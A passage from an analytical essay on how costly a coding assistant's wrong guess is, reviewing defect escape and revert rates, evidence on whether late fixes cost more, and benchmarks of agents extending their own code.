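For production, *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,128 defects that developers fixed after release and 186,392 that they fixed before it, from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The defects fixed after release make up 3.7% of the total, slightly below the invented 5%. However, the researchers did not set out to estimate an escape rate, and they classified each defect from clues in the bug report. For example, they treated steps to reproduce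 a problem as a sign of a user's report and a mention of a failed test as a sign of an internal one. A manual check of 400 reports found 3% in the wrong category, an error rate nearly as large as the 3.7% itself.

*Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports an even lower rate for a smaller project, with 110 defects found during in-house testing and 2, or 1.8% of the total, found after release. One of those two came from a rare case missing from the design diagrams, and the other from a configuration problem that the testers could not reproduce.

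With the flatter repair ratio and 2,000 minutes of damage, a production share of 3.7% gives a threshold of 0.94, and 1.8% gives 0.89. These are not far from the example's 0.95, but they are averages over many kinds of bug. A wrong unit is probably harder to catch than most bugs because the assistant's own test repeats it. Yang and colleagues also saw review agents accept misleading descriptions and code comments. If review and testing each caught only 20% of such errors and 60% reached production, L would be about 1,214 minutes and the threshold would be 0.996. A team should therefore estimate how often errors from the specific kind of guess escape review and testing, rather than use the rates for all bugs.

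### Failure rates and reverts

Many companies track their change failure rate, the share of all changes that cause a failure in production. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* gives an industry benchmark of 4%, with swings of 3 percentage points at many organizations. This rate has a different denominator from the 5% in the refund example, which is a share of faulty changes only. If 10% of a team's changes contain an error and 4% of all its changes fail in production, then 40% of the faulty changes escape. Using 4% as the escape rate would make L far too low.

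Researchers who compare AI-written code with human code often count reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that the revert rate in the 90 days after a merge was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. At Google, Tran and colleagues found that AI-written C++ had about 0.9 times the revert rate of human code, but about 1.3 times the build failures and 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked submission. They conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors. The data fit this conclusion, but it also means that AI-written code takes more work during build and review.

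Revert rates should not be used as values of q. Kraishan found a rate of 10.5% for Claude Code, while *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 1.1%. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later changes to the main file in each pull request, and the other paper compared individual commits, so the two percentages measure different things. Neither method counts how many wrong guesses there were to begin with. Developers also revert correct code when plans change, and they fix many bugs without reverting anything.

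The comparison with people is also uneven. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers mainly give agents simple, repetitive work, such as documentation, dependency updates and tests. A low revert rate on such tasks is weak evidence of how the same agents would do at writing payout code.

### How much damage production failures do

Surveys show that production failures linked to AI are common, but they don't measure how likely any one change is to cause a failure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large companies, 81% of whom said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the research. Even if the figure is accurate, the risk per change could be very low.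 If each change had a 1 in 3,600 risk of causing an incident, a company that merged 6,000 AI-assisted changes in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one incident.

More changes can therefore raise total damage even if quality doesn't fall. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer attributes the company's recent reliability problems to the pace of change rather than to poor AI code. If the failures are independent, the faster pace doesn't affect L for a single guess. It raises L if engineers have to deal with several failures at once and each outage lasts longer as a result.

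Leaving code alone can also do damage. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical teams hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and some of their patches causing system failures. An assistant unsure about such a patch has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of leaving the flaw open, and the second risk is part of A.

The damage from a wrong guess can also depend on the date. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to ban all code changes during major revenue periods such as the holiday season. The ban reduced the risk of outages, but only a small fraction of changes cause severe incidents, so it also held up harmless work. The company has since moved towards adjusting its controls to the risk. An online shop could likewise adjust its threshold for guessing to the time of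 year, since a wrong refund unit will affect far more customers in the weeks after Christmas than in a quiet month.

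## Whether defects really cost more to fix later

Repair effort is the part of L that software engineers have argued about most. Many believe it rises steeply with time, so that an error that takes an hour to fix at the start of a project takes a hundred hours once customers have the product. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) define the delayed issue effect as the claim that a defect takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. They asked 16 professional developers how strongly they agreed that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production and the least early on. The median answer was 5 on a five-point scale, and none of the other ten claims in the survey got more agreement. Among 30 researchers, the median was 4.

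Most of the research divides a project into requirements (what the software should do), design, coding, testing and operation. The highest cost ratios are for requirements defects that nobody notices until late. A wrong refund unit is closer to a requirements defect than to a typo, because the code does exactly what the assistant intended, but the assistant had the requirement wrong.

### Where the hundredfold figure came from

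Barry Boehm, a software engineer, first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix later. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* charted relative repair costs using figures from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defense contractor TRW. The cost rose about 100-fold for large projects and less steeply for small ones.

Nobody can now check the chart properly because, as Menzies and colleagues report, the original studies did not publish their data points, and "cost" meant calendar time in some of them and effort or price in others. Yet when they traced citations for the effect, nearly all led back to this book or to related papers by Boehm. According to TechWell (2013), Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about folklore in software engineering, thinks that the few studies behind the curve do not support it and that one of them found a ratio of 2:1 in the opposite direction.

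Boehm later narrowed the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5:1. They also said that good architecture could reduce the ratio in large, critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules. Their example was a million-line missile defense system, where, according to Menzies and colleagues, the cost of a fix rose only slowly during coding and testing.

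Many articles credit an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" with another version of the claim, that an error costs 1 unit to correct during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In a note titled *Rubric*, Bossavit traced these numbers to a popular textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites 1981 course notes on software inspections. The institute was essentially a training program for IBM employees. Pressman wrote that the ratios came from real cost data on large projects, but if that data exists, it is at least 45 years old and nobody has produced it.

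Later articles made the source sound more authoritative. Bossavit's follow-up note, also titled *Rubric*, describes a 2003 article that called the course notes a "monograph" and a 2006 web article that said the institute "has reported" the figures. The 2006 article summarized the figures in a sentence that contradicts its own chart. Bossavit searched for part of that sentence and found it on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly works.

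*Diseased disciplines* describes a similar mistake with a 1999 chart by Robert Grady. The chart covers defects found after release and shows that they cost more to fix the earlier they were introduced. Other authors cite it as evidence that defects cost more to fix the later they are found, which is a different claim. Grady also wrote in 1989 that his study had not recorded repair times accurately, so he used averages from other studies.

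The ratios could be accurate despite their poor sourcing, since the IBM course may have described real projects. But a team that borrows the ratios can't find out what kind of software they came from or what counted as a cost.

### Studies that found a rise

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA study, estimates how the cost of fixing errors grows in systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. It sets the cost of correcting a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit.

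| Phase in which the team finds the error | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or building | 7–16 |
| Integration and testing | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The ranges are wide because the researchers used three methods: a bottom-up estimate, a breakdown of a project's total cost, and a top-down estimate for a hypothetical project. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* lists the results separately. For errors found during testing, the bottom-up method gives 21 units, the total cost breakdown gives 61 to 78, and the hypothetical project gives 157 to 186, which is well outside the range in the NASA summary. For errors found in operation, the highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest, so these figures support a steep rise but give little indication of how steep it is.

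The NASA paper also listed nine sets of ratios from earlier sources, which it described as studies. Menzies and colleagues looked into all nine and found real project data behind only one, Boehm's 1981 book. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one was an extrapolation from defect counts in a single project, and two had no identifiable source. This weakens Berry's argument that correcting a requirements error during programming costs ten times as much as writing the code correctly from the start. Berry takes the factor of ten from the median of the same list, so the fictitious examples count as much towards it as Boehm's data. These findings do not discredit NASA's own estimates.

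Better evidence comes from *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski. It examines 588 requirements defects from four and a half years of work at Bosch on a voltage converter for hybrid vehicles. Reviewers caught 509 of them in the requirements reviews. The team recorded the working hours for 76 of those found later, including the time to correct everything the defect had affected. The average rose from 3.4 hours for defects found during further work on the requirements to 5.4 in design review, 19.9 in system testing and 22.7 in vehicle testing, which is 6.7 times the first figure.

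Seven of the 588 were guesses much like the one in the refund example. Engineers had entered plausible values for some parameters so they could run a test before they had information about the hardware, and had then forgotten to replace them. Reviewers caught all seven. The parameter errors that did reach later phases took about 12 hours each to fix.

The Bosch data are unusual in counting hours of work per defect, but they come from one project, and some of the averages cover only a few defects. The team also didn't record hours for the 509 defects caught in requirements reviews. If those were quicker to fix than the group that averaged 3.4 hours, as seems likely, the full rise was more than a factor of 6.7.

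Older reports disagree about how much more late fixes cost. Menzies and colleagues mention workshops where participants from Toshiba and IBM gave late-to-early cost ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, without the underlying data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in a project. Records of more than 66,000 defects at Hughes Aircraft suggest that costs need not rise exponentially, or even at every phase.

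### Working time and waiting time

Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) gives a modern version of the curve. It reports that engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they notice it while writing the code and in hours if it comes up in review, but that delivering a fix can take days once the defect reaches production. If an early fix takes 10 minutes of work and a late one takes two eight-hour days, the ratio is 96, close to Boehm's.

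It is unclear whether these are days of work. The article defines cost as the time an engineer spends fixing an issue, which suggests that they are. But it also discusses how long a fix takes to deliver. It reports that when a task had passed through three or more owners, close to half of its total duration went on reassignments before it reached the right person. A task can sit in a queue for days without anyone working on it. Facebook gives neither the number of defects nor the average times, so readers can't separate working time from waiting time.

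The distinction matters for L because only working time belongs in F, the repair effort. Suppose a developer spends 30 minutes correcting the refund code, waits three hours for a reviewer and releases the fix the next morning. The repair took about a day from start to release, but only perhaps 40 minutes of work, including the reviewer's time. The wait is harmless if no customer asks for a refund that night. If the payout program keeps running, the extra wrong payments belong in D, the damage.

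### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues ran what they believe was the largest test to date of the delayed issue effect. Their database held 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects, and they left out 41 projects that had too few defects. The remaining 171 projects date from 2006 to 2014, were mostly in the United States and Mexico, and included banking systems, shopping sites and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Developers who follow it log their time in minutes, check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes and then have colleagues inspect it.

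Developers logged their time against planned tasks, such as a design inspection or a round of tests. The researchers divided the working time for each task, excluding interruptions, by the number of defects the task dealt with. If three people inspected a design for 30 minutes and found nine defects, each defect counted as 10 minutes of work.

This method includes the meetings and test runs that developers leave out when they estimate repair time. It also counts routine checking as time spent on defects, which can hide a rise in repair time. Suppose that, for each defect, a review takes 10 minutes of reading and 2 minutes of repair, while a test takes 10 minutes of running and 10 minutes of repair. The total time per defect rises by a factor of 1.7, from 12 minutes to 20, although the repair takes five times as long.

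The paper's definition of the effect is strict. Late defects must be "very much" harder to resolve, so the figure for each phase has to exceed the sum of the figures for all earlier phases. Figures of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would qualify, but figures that rose by 50% at each phase would not, even though they would be five times as high after four steps. The conclusions rely more on a statistical test, which treated two phases as different only if the difference was significant at the 99% confidence level and wasn't small. A difference counted as small unless a random defect from the slower phase took longer than one from the faster phase at least about 60% of the time.

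These are the median minutes per defect:

| Where the defect began | First check recorded | Unit testing | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant increase was for planning defects, which took 8 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 at unit testing. Requirements defects took 13 minutes at requirements review and 33 at integration testing, but this difference was not significant. The times varied so much that the test could have missed a real difference. For requirements defects in system testing, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes, more than four times the median.

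Among requirements defects, the slowest tenth of repairs took more than 42 minutes at requirements review and more than 126 minutes in system testing, again a threefold rise. The data are much stronger evidence against a hundredfold increase in these projects than against a twofold or threefold one. The paper's discussion mentions a rise of "2.16 to 4.37" between the phase before development and integration testing, but its tables give 1.50 for the median and 1.97 for the 90th percentile.

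The study has no data from after delivery, the stage to which Boehm and Basili applied their factor of 100. The researchers reply that earlier papers reported steep increases well before delivery, including a 40-fold rise between requirements and acceptance testing, so an effect of that size should have shown up in their data. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the classic curve, but an online shop still can't use the study to estimate the cost of repairing a live payout system.

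The projects were also small. The median team had six people and finished in 61 days, so few defects had much later work built on them. The researchers looked for a steep rise in subsets of the data, but the largest subset held only 17 projects, too few for a reliable answer. The Team Software Process is designed largely to remove risk early, and teams that choose it may be more disciplined than most. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it, and licensing income from the method partly funded the study. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have reduced it elsewhere.

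These results are also hard to use for setting a threshold because L requires average costs, and the tables give medians and 90th percentiles. If one repair in 50 took two working weeks, it would add 96 minutes to the average but would not show up in either figure. The harm from defects can be that uneven. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime.

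### Thousands of fixes in one avionics project

Derek Jones, who analyzes software engineering data, examined a single safety-critical project in more detail. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* fits a curve to about 7,000 defects and finds that repair time rises roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. If repair time followed the square root exactly, a defect found four phases later would take twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. The fit simplifies by treating every pair of neighboring phases as equally far apart.

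The number of phases between making a mistake and discovering it is a poor predictor of how long a particular fix will take. In *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (Shape of Code, 2020), Jones fitted a slightly different curve to 7,503 fixes from the same aircraft software project. The number of phases explained only 6% of the variation in repair time. Adding who made the fix raised this to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest.

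Nearly three-quarters of the fixes took less than 10 minutes. The team had to record every mistake, including typing errors that developers elsewhere would correct without recording them. Trivial fixes could hide a steeper rise among serious defects, so Jones repeated the analysis without fixes that took less than 5 or 10 minutes. There was still a modest upward trend.

Some people who taught the steep curve have changed their minds. Wilson (2021) taught it for more than twenty years but accepted the result from the 171 projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, while still wondering how widely it applies. Four undergraduate textbooks on Wilson's shelf taught that the cost of fixing a defect grows exponentially with delay.

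### The case for a steep curve

Defenders of the steep curve have a plausible mechanism, which Steve McConnell, a software consultant, explained in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* (Windows Tech Journal, 1997). One sentence in a requirements document can turn into several design diagrams, then hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user instructions. Anyone who corrects the sentence late also has to change everything that came from it. McConnell wrote that a late correction costs 50 to 200 times as much as an early one. He credited the figure to a 1988 paper by Boehm and Papaccio, so it is not independent of Boehm's earlier work.

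*Software Development's Defect Cost Increase*, a poster from McConnell's company Construx, says that removing requirements and architecture errors before detailed construction cuts the cost of rework by 90–99%, which means that fixing them later costs 10 to 100 times as much. It also says that the curve applies to software built in short cycles, which would answer the objection that Boehm's data came from an era of long, rigid projects. The poster gives no data for either claim.

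*Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Ladkin, 2018) offers a more careful defense. Ladkin, who works on system safety, agrees with Bossavit that nobody has proved the claim, but thinks a rough number is more useful than none. If each change to the requirements forces several changes to the design, and each of those forces several to the code and then to the tests, costs multiply at every phase. Ladkin recalls that Boehm put the factor at 4.6 per phase. Over three steps, that multiplies the cost by about 97, close to the often-quoted factor of 100.

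The weak point is the assumption that every change multiplies, since a wrong requirement may affect 50 files or only a single line that nothing else uses. Under this mechanism, repair costs should grow with the amount of work that depends on the mistake, and time matters only because dependent work tends to accumulate. For projects without clear phases, Jones suggests measuring distance by counting the pieces of code that depend on the mistake. This suits coding assistants better than phases do, because an agent can interpret a request and design, write and test a solution within ten minutes.

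The mechanism may also explain why the effort of fixing defects later grew so little in the small projects that Menzies and colleagues studied. The median project had 4,200 lines of code, so an error had limited room to spread, and modern tools make it easier to find and change the code it did reach.

### Hard defects tend to surface late

Even a steep curve would not prove that delay makes defects harder to fix, because the defects people find late may have been harder from the start. A reader's comment on *Diseased disciplines* gives the example of a routine that adds up a list of numbers. An error in a simple version shows up at once, but a version that splits the work across several processors may fail only rarely, so its errors survive longer. They are also harder to fix because the code is more complicated.

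Another reader describes a similar problem in cancer research. The reader's father, a surgeon, complained that almost all studies of early detection assumed that a small tumor had been caught early. Some of those tumors may simply have been slow-growing and less dangerous, so the patients would have done better no matter when doctors found the tumors.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a project has 90 easy defects that take 10 minutes each to fix and 10 hard ones that take 200 minutes each, whenever they are fixed. Review catches 90% of the easy defects but only 20% of the hard ones, and testing catches the rest. The average repair then takes about 15 minutes in review and 99 minutes in testing. The ratio is 6.8, almost exactly the rise at Bosch, even though delay doesn't make any defect take longer to fix.

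The most expensive defect in Bosch's records fits this explanation. It took 86 hours to fix, and the requirements reviews missed it because it involved 16 requirements spread across several documents. That complexity probably also made it expensive to fix, so finding it earlier might have saved only part of the 86 hours. Drawing on other studies, the newsletter Computer Things (2021) tentatively reaches a similar conclusion, that late bugs do cost more, but mainly because some kinds of bug are more expensive than others. In one analysis it cites, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and poor performance across a whole system.

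However, differences between types of defect do not seem to explain the whole rise at Bosch. For defects classed as incomplete requirements, the average repair took 5 hours during requirements work and 38 hours in vehicle testing. For incorrect requirements, the average rose from 3 hours to 33. Both increases are steeper than the overall one, but each average covers two to five defects, and defects of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty.

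Selection can also make a real effect look smaller. If careful inspections catch most of the serious design errors early, testers are left with simpler ones, and the average repair time may not rise even though each defect would have taken longer to fix if found later. This could have happened in the 171 projects, where teams put a lot of effort into early inspection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant identical defects and choose at random when developers learn about them, which none of the studies above did.

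To set the abstention threshold, a team with records of similar guesses can calculate L from the actual repair times at each stage, whatever made the late repairs slow. Selection does cause an error if the team instead multiplies an early repair time by a published ratio. In the made-up project, that method would predict that a defect that takes 10 minutes to fix early would take 68 minutes to fix late, when it would still take 10.

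### Which ratio to use for which system

Published ratios usually compare later repair costs with the cost of a fix in the requirements phase, but a coding assistant's guess first appears as code, after much of the increase has already happened. In the figures NASA took from Boehm's book, a requirements error costs 1 unit to fix during requirements, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. A team comparing a repair in code review with one in testing would use the last two figures, which give a ratio of 5.

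For small software that a team can test and release easily, measured working times support the estimate that fixing a defect later takes between 1 and 3 times as long, up to release. The ratio is near the bottom of this range for coding mistakes and nearer the top for mistaken requirements. In the 171 projects, coding mistakes took 10 minutes to fix in code review, 12 in unit testing and 16 in acceptance testing, which matches the lower ratio in the refund calculation.

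Boehm and Basili's 5:1 is a reasonable ratio for the cost of fixing defects after release in small, noncritical systems, though they published no data with it. If repair costs in review, testing and production were in the ratio 1:2.5:5, the refund threshold would be 0.68, before counting any rework or damage.

Products that include hardware justify a higher ratio. The Bosch project supports a factor of about 7 for requirements defects that survive until vehicle testing, and the cost after sale could be much greater. Jones (2018), in *Another question*, observes that defects are generally cheap to fix where code is cheap to run, and expensive where engineers need costly equipment or have to update many devices in the field. How a fix reaches customers may therefore be a better guide to its cost than the number of phases that have passed.

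For spacecraft and military aircraft, fixing an error in the testing phase plausibly costs at least 20 times as much as fixing it in the requirements phase, since all three of NASA's methods gave a factor of at least 21. These factors include work on hardware. NASA's range for errors found in operation is too wide to use as a multiplier, so a project of this kind has to estimate the cost of its own late repairs. For software in general, nobody has produced good evidence that late fixes cost 100 times as much.

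Nearly all these data come from repairs that people made without coding agents. Shape of Code's *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026) reports that writing code took an average of 32% of the total time in 289 safety-critical projects. Even if an agent rewrites code in seconds, much of the work of reviewing, testing and releasing a late fix remains. The ratio of late to early repair time could therefore rise even as both times get shorter. If agents cut an early repair from 10 minutes to 1 and a late one from 50 to 20, the ratio goes from 5 to 20. But if asking a question takes as long as before, the abstention threshold should fall, because both kinds of repair take less time.

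## How errors spread when assistants build on their own code

An error spreads when later code relies on it, so that fixing the original mistake means changing the later code too. Suppose the assistant stores refunds in cents in a column that should hold dollars, so a $25 refund is saved as 2500. The next day it writes an email that tells customers how much they will get back, and it divides the stored amount by 100 to show $25. If someone then corrects the column without changing the email, customers will read that they are getting 25 cents.

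A wrong guess can also become evidence for itself. An agent that later checks which unit the column uses will find 2500 recorded for a $25 item and reasonably but wrongly conclude that amounts are in cents. The same check would have given the right answer before the first guess.

### A simple model of rework

Let n be the number of dependents, meaning the programs, tests and reports that somebody would have to change, and let w be the average time it takes to correct one. The rework R, one of the parts of L, is then

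R = nw.

If people and agents make m further changes before anyone finds the error, and a share s of them rely on it, then n = sm. With 60 further changes, 5% of which rely on the wrong unit, three programs need correcting, which takes 180 minutes at an hour each. An agent that makes 60 changes in an afternoon can create as much rework in that time as a small team does in a month.

In the refund example with nearly flat repair times, three dependent programs raised the threshold only from 0.54 to 0.75, because they didn't exist until the code was in production and 5% of wrong guesses got that far. An agent may write all three programs in one session, before anyone has reviewed the column. The three hours of rework then apply to every wrong guess, even one found early, so L is 190.8 minutes and the threshold is 0.97. An agent should therefore require more confidence in a guess the more it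 will build on it before the next check that could catch an error.

Dependents can have dependents of their own, such as a tax report that reads the payout program's records. If each has 0.5 dependents on average, three direct dependents lead to about six in total. If each has two, the total reaches 21 after two further rounds. Good program design keeps this number down. When every program gets refund amounts through one shared function, a developer can often correct only that function.

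### The same tasks on clean code and on the agent's own code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark originally named EvoClaw, tests how agents cope with their own earlier work. It replays part of the history of seven open-source projects. The researchers grouped the projects' commits into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that changes 27 files on average, and worked out which ones depend on others.

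In continuous runs, an agent receives each milestone after finishing the ones before it and builds on the code it has already written. In independent runs, it starts the same milestone from the original project's code. Of the 12 models the researchers tested in continuous runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38%, while leading models scored above 80% on independent tasks.

The score separates new features from regressions, which are old features that stop working. Recall is the share of the new feature's tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares those newly passing tests with the existing tests that the agent breaks:

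precision = (fixed + 1)/(fixed + broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Breaking even a small share of existing tests lowers precision sharply, because they far outnumber the new ones. The average milestone has 17 tests of new behavior and 6,218 of existing behavior. An agent that makes 15 of the new tests pass but breaks 30 of the existing ones has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.35. It scores only 0.50, although more than 99% of the existing tests still pass. A continuous score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the software has stopped working.

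As the continuous runs went on, agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but precision leveled off because they introduced regressions faster than they repaired them. The independent runs show that the tasks themselves were manageable. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in independent runs and 21.1% in continuous ones. In the first half of a continuous run, agents typically needed fewer steps than on the same milestones alone because they already knew the code. Their effort rose later, as errors accumulated.

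This is good evidence that errors propagate, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of the work needed to undo them. Deng and colleagues note that one early mistake can cause test failures across dozens of later milestones. If a one-line fix would make all those tests pass again, the mistake lowers the score a lot but barely raises L. Logic errors also often stopped later tests from running. A working team would probably notice that the same day, but nobody corrected the agents' code during these runs.

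The choice of projects may widen the gap too. The researchers kept milestones with many dependencies and left out much of the isolated maintenance work common in ordinary projects. They also could not rule out that models had seen the projects in training, which would probably help more on the original code than on an agent's own version. They sorted the mistakes that started the chains into faulty logic, missing parts and unnecessary changes, so the results don't show how many were guesses.

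### Early designs and later requests

Agents in SWE-Milestone worked on software that people had already designed, but *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has them start from nothing. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and extends the code it wrote before, without the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version has done nothing wrong yet, but it must then rewrite much of the program to add the next languages.

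The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and agents never see the tests. Agents have to infer some unusual cases without being able to ask anyone, so the benchmark in effect measures how well they guess.

No agent completed any problem in SlopCodeBench. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, on 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the new request on 28.1%, so nearly half of those checkpoints failed an older test. Across all models, the pass rate for core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Some of the decline may come from harder requests, because SlopCodeBench, unlike SWE-Milestone, has no runs that begin later checkpoints from clean code.

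Orlanski and colleagues also measured how hard the code would be to change, using "erosion" and "verbosity". Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the repositories.

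Tangled code should raise w, because a developer has to understand more of it before making a correction. But the benchmark's results give a reason not to treat erosion as a measure of cost. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code did not lead to fewer failures over three to eight checkpoints, though it might still help over a longer project or help a human maintainer.

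Newer models have barely changed the main result. By November 2026, the best strict score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard was 16.3%, from GPT-6 Astra, which passed 32 checkpoints compared with GPT-5.5's 29. The best score on new requests alone was 32.1%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have done far better on single bug reports in existing projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The gap is consistent with the idea that building on one's own code is a separate difficulty. It could also mean that some hidden tests expect answers that the specifications leave open, though the researchers reviewed the tests for this. A checkpoint fails if a single test fails, so software that mostly works can still get a low score.

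### What stays in real repositories

Outside benchmarks, people review and repair what agents write. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that remained anyway. They collected 302,600 commits from 6,299 public repositories, all commits whose records showed that one of five AI assistants had taken part. They ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, on the code just before and after each commit. For nearly every new issue, they checked whether it was still present in the latest version.

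The paper reports 484,366 new issues, and 22.7% of those tracked were still in the code. But 89.3% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. The paper breaks survival down by age but not by type of issue, so the survival rate for bugs may be different. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue that the tools could detect.

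An issue can survive because nobody noticed it, because it does no harm, or because removing it would take too much work. Only the last reason concerns how hard late repair is. In one of the paper's examples, the agent Devin was working on Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, and added a call that passed an undefined variable as an argument. The maintainer fixed the error 42 days later by deleting the argument. The fix was still trivial, presumably because nothing else had come to rely on the error.

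Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% remained, as did 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Perhaps they fix most issues soon after the commit and leave the rest. However, the older commits came from different models and projects, and an issue counted as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

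The study does not compare AI-assisted commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. AI-assisted commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed. For a team setting a threshold, the larger limitation is that static analysis can detect an undefined variable but not a value of 2500 that should have been 25. The 484,366 issues may therefore leave out the most damaging guesses.

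### If AI makes repair cheap

The model assumes that correcting each dependent takes substantial work. If an agent can correct hundreds of them in minutes, w is close to zero and how far an error has spread hardly matters. A late repair would then take about as much work as an early one, and the cost curve that software engineers have argued about for decades would be nearly flat.

Two projects from 2026 are practical examples of this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at standard prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but there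 is outside evidence that the result works well enough to ship. Willison (2026), a software developer, found an unreleased version of Bun inside a copy of Claude Code, which is consistent with Sumner's account that Claude Code already runs on the Rust port.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Those headlines left out the human review that InfoQ describes.

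If agents can replace the foundation of a large program, they can update three programs that read a refund column. The table shows how the refund threshold changes as each correction gets quicker, using the nearly flat repair times and assuming no damage.

| Time to correct each program | Threshold if the three programs exist only by production | Threshold if they exist before review |
|---|---|---|
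| 60 minutes | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 15 minutes | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 minutes | 0.55 | 0.70 |

If each correction takes two minutes, propagation adds almost nothing to the threshold in the first case and much less than before in the second. So the objection is right about rework, at least where agents can find all the code that depends on an error and check their own corrections.

Bun's agents could check their work unusually well. The old program's test suite made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could see when the new version behaved differently. Agents have no such reference for catching a wrong guess about what the software should do. If the refund test wrongly expects 2500, an agent can rewrite the shop's code in any language, pass every test and keep the error.

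Two reviewing agents had examined every line and the full test suite had passed, but Sumner still lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One began as a guess. The agents gave a storage block a stand-in size of 64, with a note to replace it later, and nobody did. This cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. It also exposed an indexing error that the port had copied from the old code.

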